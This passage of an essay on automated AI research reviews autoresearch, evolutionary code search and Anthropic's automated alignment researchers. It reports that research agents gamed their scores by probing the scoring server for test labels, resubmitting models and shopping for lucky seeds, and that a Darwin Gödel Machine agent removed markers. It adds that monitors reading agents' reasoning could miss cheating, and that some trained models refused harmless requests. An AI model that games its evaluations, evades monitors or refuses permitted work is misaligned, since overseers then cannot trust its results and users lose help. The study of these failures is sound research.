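The agent changes the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts new text. If the score improves, the change stays and the next one builds on it. Otherwise the program reverses the change. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU.

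Fortune (2026) reports that, by Karpathy's account, an agent he left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When he applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The search had never used the larger model, so this result is better evidence than the scores on the smaller one. However, he tested the 20 changes together, so some of them may have no effect.

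In one of Karpathy's runs, the agent kept one change in 35. In another, described by Garry's List, it kept 29 of 276, or about one in ten. We can't tell from these rates how blind the search was, because nobody knows how often random changes to the same code would have been kept.

When autoresearch appeared, a reader on Hacker News said that most of the successful changes seemed to be new values for existing settings, and asked how the agent compared with ordinary automatic tuning given the same number of five-minute experiments. Karpathy replied that autoresearch was very different from tuning, partly because it could change any of the code. In another Hacker News discussion, he added that the agent learns as it goes, but that without more specific instructions it "seems to currently default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning".

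Some of autoresearch's improvements involved more than choosing numbers. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) lists a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a set of weights that lacked regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting. Both look like oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. An expert would recognise either one immediately if it were pointed out, but a tuning program that only adjusted the existing settings would have missed them. A fair test would still compare autoresearch with a simple method given the same budget, as Li and Talwalkar did for architecture search.

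### Searching for a cheaper test

All these searches depend on a quick substitute for the result people want. Autoresearch trains for five minutes, and ASI-Evolve uses tiny models or a language model's assessment of 50 documents. People chose these substitutes, and a bad choice can ruin a search. This happened in neural architecture search (NAS) when weight sharing produced rankings of architectures that turned out to be nearly unrelated to the true ones.

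*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves part of this choice to the search. A language model writes programs that solve the problem and other programs that predict how good a solution is. The system occasionally runs the real, resource-intensive evaluation and uses the outcomes to correct the predictors. The correction has to continue throughout the search because a predictor that was accurate for early solutions may fail on the unfamiliar ones that appear later. Liu and colleagues report that the evolved predictors ranked promising solutions more accurately than the first versions.

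DuoDiscover, a system from October 2026, reportedly also searches for its own low-compute evaluator. It seems to have no published paper, so outsiders can't yet check how it works.

If Janus's approach works for AI research, a search could try many more ideas for each full training run. The approach also gives the search some control over its own scoring, as the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gained by removing the markers. In Janus, real evaluations limit the damage, since their results won't match the predictor's scores if it rates worthless solutions highly. How well this works depends on how often the system can run those evaluations.

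## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In evolutionary coding systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people write the search loop and a language model writes the new programs. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let agents run the loop as well. The agents decide what to read, which experiment to try next and when to give up on an idea. They work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and their developers call them automated alignment researchers.

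### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model teaches a stronger one. In the main task, a model is given two replies to a chat message and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, labels the training examples and makes many mistakes. The student, with 4 billion, has to learn from those labels and still do about as well as it would have with correct ones.

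The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test examples, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches only 58% scores −0.1.

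Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, shared a forum and code store with the others, and could send its predictions to a server for scoring. Each training run of the student took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

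The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They had the authors' code to start from and could invent methods, while the authors had only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the server without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, one that guides the search, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing methods that happened to suit those examples.

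A better test is whether the ideas work on other data. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on tasks the search had not used, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best idea scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human baseline. The second idea scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It depended on the guesses the student could make before any training, and these were much poorer for code.

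A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimated where the teacher was likely to be wrong and relied more on the student's own predictions there. On the production data, those predictions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues had tried only one simple way of eliciting them and suspect that a better one might have helped.

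Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. But the full study reports a PGR of 0.78 for the method, so the trial provides little evidence about the best idea. The trial does support Anthropic's warning that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

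### Ten alignment failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more problems and tested the results more thoroughly. (This is a different Chen from the one behind Lion.) The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores. The rules barred training on answers from a stronger model or on questions from the benchmarks, and a monitoring model read the code before each training run.

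The score resembles PGR. It measures how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closes on each of three to five benchmarks, then takes the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 33%, while the ordinary average is 47%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, even if it improves the others.

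| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
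| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Doing harm or acting covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

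Scoring on several benchmarks seems to have been important for this. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on another, but it closed only 2.0% on a third and widened the gap by 11.9% on a fourth.

The audits also suggest that the last gains on the benchmarks made little difference to the model's behavior. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5 for deception. The top-ranked method on the benchmarks scored 5.7 and a mid-ranked one scored 5.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues checked only two failures in this way and regard the finding as an open question.

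The evaluator was supposed to reject any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but its check used so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), leaves out the word "reliably" and says that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

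Chen and colleagues also attempted production-scale work, with more success than the April trial. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and over 50 attempts, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Its data contained only about 2,400 examples. But the search used Petri audits both to choose the best attempt and to measure it, and these audits covered only ten failures, whereas the released model's training had to address many more.

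### Twenty-eight human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. These researchers wrote 30 proposals for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a result and could not revise their proposals. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. The scoring especially disadvantaged people who had one attempt, because a proposal scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal that passed the ability check scored above zero.

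The apparent size of the agents' advantage depends on which ideas are compared. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that on deception, the best agent method in each of several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals averaged 20%. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one.

Those two deception methods were also rather similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked neutrally. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict whatever it was told.

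The experiment is good evidence that many attempts with feedback beat one attempt without it, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas than people. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

Cost may matter more than insight here. An agent costs about $4 an hour in language-model fees, not counting the GPU, and the human researchers received $150. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that agents might use "brute force" to make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is the old argument for blind search, which works well when trials are cheap.

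### Agents that choose the same ideas

Unlike blind search, which spreads over the whole search space, these agents often crowded into a few parts of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that scoring ideas one at a time cannot reveal this. A thousand ideas may each be new and still follow a handful of templates.

Wen and colleagues therefore had Claude sort the ideas into 11 families and measured their variety by Shannon entropy,

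*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of ideas in family *i*. If every agent works in the same family, *H* is 0. If a team divides evenly between four families, *H* is 2 bits.

The study compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The second team received no directions and soon concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The second team scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline but far below the first team's 0.97.

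The agents' own judgement about where to look was therefore a poor guide to the whole space. Another finding from April supports this. During development, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and agents that worked from this pool did much worse. The ideas leaned heavily towards self-training, and many that sounded principled did not work.

The August agents also converged, but this time it did not seem to hurt. On seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the methods. On sycophancy, 98% of methods used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues tried to widen the search for jailbreak defences by giving the five agents in a team five different human proposals. These teams began with more variety than teams that shared one proposal (1.9 bits compared with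 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, variety was about 0.4 bits in every kind of team, equivalent to 92% of methods belonging to one family and the rest to another. Teams with no human proposals finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Variety helped in April but not in August, possibly because the August failures were well studied and the agents had read a survey of the known remedies, so the popular approach was often a good one. The April result also comes from one team per condition, whereas the jailbreak experiment repeated each condition seven times.

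Even in August, the popular approach was not always the best. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which a language model rejected any proposal it found too obvious. The best method then closed 34% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, while the score on power seeking stayed at 41%. In the audits, the less obvious method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Knowledge of the literature makes an agent's proposals less blind, but it can also keep the agent away from ideas that are as good or better.

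### Reading the logs

An agent that runs experiments can learn more from a failed experiment than the score. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores below zero because the gradients grew out of control during training. An evolutionary search that uses only the score may drop the idea and all related ideas. An agent can read the training log, find the cause, change a setting and rerun the experiment, and the idea may turn out to be strong.

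This makes the next proposal less blind, because it depends on why the last one failed. The authors conclude that future work should improve agents of this kind instead of evolutionary search. They also expect the agents to benefit from every general improvement in language models, which a fixed rule for selection and mutation would not. They do grant evolutionary search one advantage: it can force continued exploration of neglected directions.

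They base their preference on development runs that they did not validate at full scale, and they publish no scores for the comparison. The two approaches may also be more compatible than they suggest, since ASI-Evolve combines a database of scored programs with an analyser that reads the logs.

The same development runs led the team to remove most of the structure it had imposed on the agents. Agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, from proposal to plan to code to full training, than with none. Without a fixed sequence, an agent with a doubtful assumption would first test it in a quick experiment and train fully only if it held. If that is right, some of the agents' success came from choosing experiments well, which counting the ideas they tried would not measure.

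### Gaming the score

In the April study, the agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Others used the scoring server to learn about the test labels, or tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

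Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified these entries. Catching them was difficult because some ideas that relied on patterns in the maths and coding data also passed tests on unfamiliar questions, which were from a different source for maths and more difficult for coding. For this reason, Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the search and recommend testing every discovery on entirely new datasets.

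The August study had stricter rules, and its monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One flagged attempt reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result. The monitor was a language model that read the agents' reasoning, so it could have missed cheating that did not appear there.

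A search can reward the wrong thing even when no agent breaks a rule. In one experiment, 12 agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten measures at once. The highest-scoring version got 48 points, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this fault. Chen and colleagues had foreseen the problem and added a check for it. Without that check, selection would have favoured a less helpful model.

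### Whether people could follow the ideas

Wen and colleagues describe most of the April ideas as simple and intuitive, but single out one, Overlap Density, as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples have the same label. People might not have thought of this combination of measurements, but they can follow it fairly easily. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

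They also tracked the complexity of the methods, since an agent might keep adding tricks until nobody could tell which ones mattered. They counted the lines of code and the lines in a short outline of each method, and had Claude rate how complex the code was. Complexity rose with PGR at first, but later stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising. One reason may be that the agents often removed parts of a method to see whether they helped, and dropped those that did not.

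The August study was less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each method from 1 to 100 based on its written description, and the ratings rose over the run for every failure. Later methods also performed better, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones had little or no advantage. Some of the added complexity may therefore have been unnecessary. The two studies measured different things, and neither directly tested how well people understood the methods.

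Chen and colleagues did more to make the work readable. Before each training run, the agent had to write a paper giving its reasons, its formula and at least five references. The system then locked the text so that the agent could not invent a justification after seeing the score, the way Stein and Lipton's imaginary scientist does. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.

Such a paper records why the agent expected a method to work, which may not be why it worked. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues investigated why methods worked by running the search again with some techniques forbidden. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6.0% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed up to 18.7%, and the unrestricted search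 reached 26.4%. The winning method steered the frozen copy's internal activity away from sycophancy and then trained the model to match the copy. These results are only suggestive because each condition was run once, but this kind of comparison can help explain why a method scores well.

### The forecast of an "alien science"

Wen and colleagues expect the agents' ideas to become harder to follow. They write that if developers reward only outcomes, hard-to-verify ideas will eventually appear, and then "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They call this possibility alien science. They propose, but have not yet tested, legibility training, which would presumably reward agents for work that people can understand.

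*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains how this could become dangerous even if the agents have no wish to deceive. It argues that training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers are not used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

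They are mainly concerned with questions that have no clear measure of success, such as whether a large body of evidence shows that a new AI system is safe. Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate because they measure a method's success with benchmarks chosen in advance. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

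Rewarding outcomes does not necessarily produce strange ideas, at least at first. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to propose research ideas, with rewards based on how the ideas performed when another agent carried them out. The average reward rose, but the best ideas did not improve, and the system increasingly proposed simple ones. The other agent failed more often when carrying out complicated ideas, which may have trained the system to avoid them. This pressure would be weaker if agents could carry out complicated ideas reliably, so the shift that Wen and colleagues predict may only appear as agents become better engineers.

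## How blind the searches were

AutoML-Zero's programs came from random mutation, while Anthropic's agents read the research literature before choosing a training method. Most of the other searches fall between these two extremes.

| System | Proposer | Candidates tried | Feedback | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Small network that learns from scores | 12,800 networks | Score | List of layer types and settings |
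| AmoebaNet | Random mutation | 20,000 networks | Score | Template and operations |
| AutoML-Zero | Random mutation | Up to 10,000 a second per core | Score | 65 operations and three empty functions |
| Lion | Random mutation | 200,000–300,000 programs per run, about a tenth of them tested | Score | 45 functions and AdamW as the start |
| DiscoRL | Gradient | One rule, adjusted continuously | Gradient | Training games and the form of the rule |
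| FunSearch | Language model | About a million programs | Score | The whole program except one short function |
| AlphaEvolve | Two language models | Thousands of programs | Scores and test output | Starting program and evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agent | 80 rounds of new agents | Score and logs of failed tasks | First agent and benchmark |
| ASI-Evolve (architectures) | Language model | 1,773 designs | Score, logs and written analysis | DeltaNet and notes from 100 papers |
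| Autoresearch | Coding agent | 700 changes in one run | Score and the agent's earlier attempts | Training code already tuned by hand |
| Anthropic's researchers | Coding agents | 1,601 methods in August | Scores and, in April, training logs | Models, benchmarks and rules |

Evolutionary coding systems also try fewer programs now than FunSearch did. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops after 800 programs on each mathematical problem. It asks the language model for up to seven different programs in a single reply, and for more of them when the search has stalled.

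The falling counts suggest that proposals became less blind, but they don't measure how much. The tasks differ, and so does the compute each test takes. Anthropic's August agents trained a model for about 30 minutes per method, so a million methods would have taken 57 years on one GPU. A team with enough compute for only 1,600 tests will report about 1,600, however good its proposer is. AmoebaNet's mutations were blind, but 20,000 were enough because people had filled the search space with good designs.

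Properly measuring how blind each search was would mean comparing its proposer with random draws from the same space. That comparison is hardly worth running for the language-model systems, because most random edits to a Python file would make it crash. Researchers have instead asked how much evolutionary search adds to a model that can already write good programs.

### How much selection can contribute

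Information theory limits how much information selection can add. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so choosing one of *m* takes log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) bits. If a search tests *m* candidates that were equally likely to win and keeps the best, the tests add log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) bits. Choosing one candidate from a million adds about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text at eight bits each.

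Selecting repeatedly is much more efficient. If every round tests *m* new candidates and the next round builds on the winner, selection contributes log<sub>2</sub>(*m*)/*m* bits per candidate:

| Candidates per round (*m*) | Bits per round | Bits per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 0.00002 |

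The slope of ln(*m*)/*m* is (1 − ln *m*)/*m*², which is zero when *m* = *e*, about 2.72. The best whole number is therefore three, and this kind of selection contributes at most about 0.53 bits per candidate.

The rule is slightly different for autoresearch, which keeps or reverses one change at a time. If a share *q* of changes survives, each verdict contributes on average

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log<sub>2</sub>(*q*) − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*)

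bits, which reaches its maximum of one bit when half the changes survive. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes out of 700, so each verdict contributed about 0.19 bits and the whole two-day run about 130. That is roughly 16 characters of text.

A long program contains far more information than this. AlphaEvolve's matrix program went through 15 mutations. If each was the best of 300 candidates, selection contributed 15 × 8.2 = 123 bits. A program of 100 lines with 40 characters each would hold 4,000 bits, even if code were so predictable that each character carried only one bit. On these assumptions, about 97% of the program's information must have come from the starting code, the search space or the language model's training.

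AutoML-Zero had no starting program and no trained model, so it relied much more on selection. About one random program in 10 million solved linear regression, which amounts to 23 bits of selection, and the tasks with a success rate of one in a trillion needed 40 bits. This much selection was feasible because each test took a fraction of a millisecond. Selection is very slow when each test requires a long training run, and Byrnes treats slow outer loops as a reason to expect people to keep designing the learning algorithms.

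Blindness itself can be put on this scale. A proposer that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts leaves 10 bits to selection, and one that succeeds once in 20 leaves 4.3. The better proposer's knowledge is therefore worth 5.7 bits for every gain. (Bits measure how unlikely a choice was and say nothing about its value. The few bits that come from selection may be the ones nobody knew beforehand.)

### What richer feedback adds

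This limit applies to a search that learns only which candidate won. Extra information helps only if the proposer can use it. If a program fails 30 of 200 tests, for example, the list of failures can carry up to 200 bits, one for each test. A gradient gives even more information, with a direction for every weight in a network.

A score alone seems to be of little use to a language model. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) compares three versions of an AlphaEvolve-style loop. The first showed the model the best earlier programs with their scores, the second showed the same programs without scores, and the third showed earlier programs without selecting the good ones. Selecting good programs mattered more than showing their scores. The paper's explanation is that a score shows how well a program did but not why, so the model learns mainly by imitating good examples.

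More specific feedback can help. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) tested a loop on programs that use a language model to rank search results. These programs have several parts, and improving one may harm another. When the loop's model received a record for each part instead of one overall score, the loop found better programs faster.

### Sampling without evolution

The simplest way to separate the effect of a model's knowledge from the effect of selection is to ask the model for many programs, show it no results, and keep the best program at the end. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, ran this control on four problems: admissible sets, two kinds of bin packing, and finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

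In one condition, GPT-3.5 wrote up to 100,000 programs from the same prompt. In the other, the prompt contained the best program so far, and the model had 500 attempts to improve on it. The 500 attempts gave better and more consistent results. Larger models did not help either, and GPT-4 did no better than models a fraction of its size. With 10,000 attempts each, eight of the nine models produced a best program 4.2% to 4.6% short of the best known result. Only UniXcoder, from an earlier generation, was clearly worse, at 9.15%.

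This is strong evidence for evolution, but it comes from models that are now old. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) returned to the question with Gemini 2.5 and got a very different answer. It used two baselines. Independent sampling asks for programs one at a time and keeps the best. Sequential sampling writes 20 programs, shows the model three of them when it asks for the next 20, and starts again after ten rounds. The three are chosen at random from those that ran without errors, so programs build on earlier ones but a high score gives no advantage until the end.

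The evolutionary opponents were ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE, which specialises in machine-learning competitions. The last two columns count the problems on which each baseline matched or beat the evolutionary system:

| Task | Opponent | Budget per problem | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
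| Hard optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The comparison has some weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, and a $20 budget may be too small for evolution to show an advantage. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, both baselines found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget. These results give no evidence that more sampling would have closed that gap.

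The problem formulations and hints that people supplied often mattered more than the search method. In one problem, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound on a quantity involving a function and its Fourier transform. AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could use a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. They also found that ShinkaEvolve solved the circle-packing puzzle in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them.

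Selection can also fail because the scores are noisy. In another experiment, the searches designed ways for a small language model to answer competition maths questions, and scored each design on 90 answers. The chosen designs' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had mostly picked designs that had scored well by luck. Retesting the most promising designs before choosing a winner largely fixed the problem.

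### Equal budgets

A fair comparison also has to count the tokens each proposal uses. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so it is longer than a plain request. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analyses 600 runs with three search strategies and five tasks, and finds that one evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples. With equal token budgets, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations.

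Evolution looks better than plain prompting when both get the same number of proposals. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a test with programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Plain prompting gained little after its first few proposals, while evolution kept improving.

The difficulty of the task matters too. In bin packing, *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) found no significant advantage in having a model revise a parent program over sampling a new one from scratch. On harder instances, combining pieces from a stored population helped, but revising a single parent still did not. A plausible explanation is that strong models can now solve the easier tasks in one attempt, so selection adds little there, but it still helps when a solution has to be built up from parts.

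*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) ran a similar test of Autoresearch against ordinary tuning programs, with the same computing budget for both. When both could only adjust a fixed list of settings, the tuning programs consistently won, mainly because fewer of their trials ran out of memory. Letting the agent edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6. The language models had trouble keeping track of earlier trials, and the tuning programs had no knowledge of neural networks to draw on. Centaur, a hybrid of the two, beat both, even when its language model had only 0.8 billion parameters.

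This weakens Karpathy's claim that autoresearch is very different from tuning, at least in terms of results. It also shows that a proposer can know a lot about the subject and still search less efficiently than an algorithm that only keeps good statistics.

### The Little Scientist

If selection adds only a little, reasoning about each experiment might add more. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent to reason this way. In every round it had to state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

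The task was to find short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. The agent wrote a program called DALE, which scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. The score is the chance that the program ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy, so guessing gives 0.5. DALE was also 11 times as fast. The first draft appeared in August 2026, and a November version adds an experiment that contradicts the first draft's premise.

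Smith tested ten versions of the agent, most of which lacked some part of the scientific method, and ran each ten times. He compared them with single draws, in which a fresh agent made only one attempt. The fair comparison for a run of 15 rounds is the best of 15 single draws, which scored 0.846 on average on the small test used during the search. The version with the full scientific method scored 0.794 and used about 111 million tokens per run, against 15 million for the draws. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat single draws made with a similar prompt.

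A minimal loop that was given only the problem, the scoring rules, a baseline program and its own last attempt clearly did best on the small test. It averaged 0.890 and used 6.9 million tokens. Its lead disappeared on 53 other datasets, where its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best single draw and 0.877 for the best program from the full method. Optimizing too hard for the small test made results on the other datasets worse. In one run, the program's score on the 53 datasets rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while its score on the small test kept rising.

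The agent predicted its results poorly. They fell inside its predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and its predictions did not improve during a run. Without the scientific method, the average best score was 0.861 when the agent saw results for each dataset and 0.823 when it saw a single number instead. With the full method, the average was higher with the single number, at 0.843 compared with 0.803. Ten runs per version are too few to be sure of either difference.

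Smith concludes that the agents were sampling and recombining what training had put into the model. That fits his data, but he tested only one model, GLM-4.7, on one task, and he acknowledges that his design can't distinguish a loop's progress from lucky draws. Wen and colleagues, whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, thought that reading the logs of failed experiments improved the next proposal. A stronger model may learn more from its failures.

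### Proposals beyond human knowledge

A sceptic could grant that language models guess well and still call them blind on the questions that matter most, the ones nobody has answered. The models' good guesses come from text that people wrote. On an unanswered question they have nothing to draw on, and their proposals may be no better than random ones.

Smith's results seem to support this, since none of his methods reliably beat the model's best single draws. But a single draw can go beyond what people already know. On the 53 datasets, DALE scored about 0.868, and the best single draw scored 0.876 on the same measure. DALE had beaten STREME, so one attempt by the model was apparently enough to match or exceed a tool that specialists had developed over many years. Smith reports that two of DALE's main ingredients were well established, but that others, such as choosing starting patterns by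 two different criteria, appear in no existing tool.

An untried idea can still be an informed guess. A model that makes an unprecedented change to a network still writes code that runs, and it avoids changes that have failed in similar cases. As a rough check, designs in ASI-Evolve's records that used new ideas were only about a third less likely to succeed than the average design. The drop would probably be much larger if the model were guessing blindly whenever it tried something unfamiliar. By comparison, random search in the work on Lion tried more than two million programs, and none beat AdamW. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and an idea counted as new in ASI-Evolve's records may only have been missing from the system's own database.

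The objection is stronger for steps that have no close precedent. AlphaEvolve's language models improved a program that computed the values in the 48-multiplication method, rather than guessing the values themselves. The new knowledge came from the evaluator, which could check whether a method was correct. When a search goes beyond human knowledge, then, the proposer supplies less of the information and testing has to supply more, so discoveries there should take few resources only where tests do.

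A search can also become less blind as it runs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes two systems, EvoTune and TTT-Discover, that retrain the language model on what the search has found. A result that took thousands of trials can then guide the next proposal, which fits Bickhard and Campbell's argument that all guidance begins as earlier selection. Most of the systems in the table leave the model's weights fixed, so a new search starts with the same model and can use earlier discoveries only if someone puts them in its prompt or database.

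## How much people could understand of what was found

People can read almost everything these searches produced, but can explain only part of it. Researchers often can't explain their own improvements either, so this is less of a break with the past than it may seem.

### The human baseline

A good example is Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, which changed a small part of the transformer. Each transformer layer contains a block that multiplies its input *x* by a set of weights, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second set:

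output = max(*xW*<sub>1</sub>, 0)*W*<sub>2</sub>

Shazeer replaced the first part with the product of two versions of the input, as in

output = (GELU(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*<sub>2</sub>

where GELU is a smoother version of the zeroing function and ⊗ multiplies matching entries. One version of the input thus acts as a gate that lets more or less of the other through. Shazeer kept the total number of weights the same and trained a model with each variant to fill in missing text. The table shows five of the eight results:

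| Block | Log-perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 |
| Swish (another smooth function), no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate, no smooth function | 1.648 |
| Gate with GELU | 1.633 |

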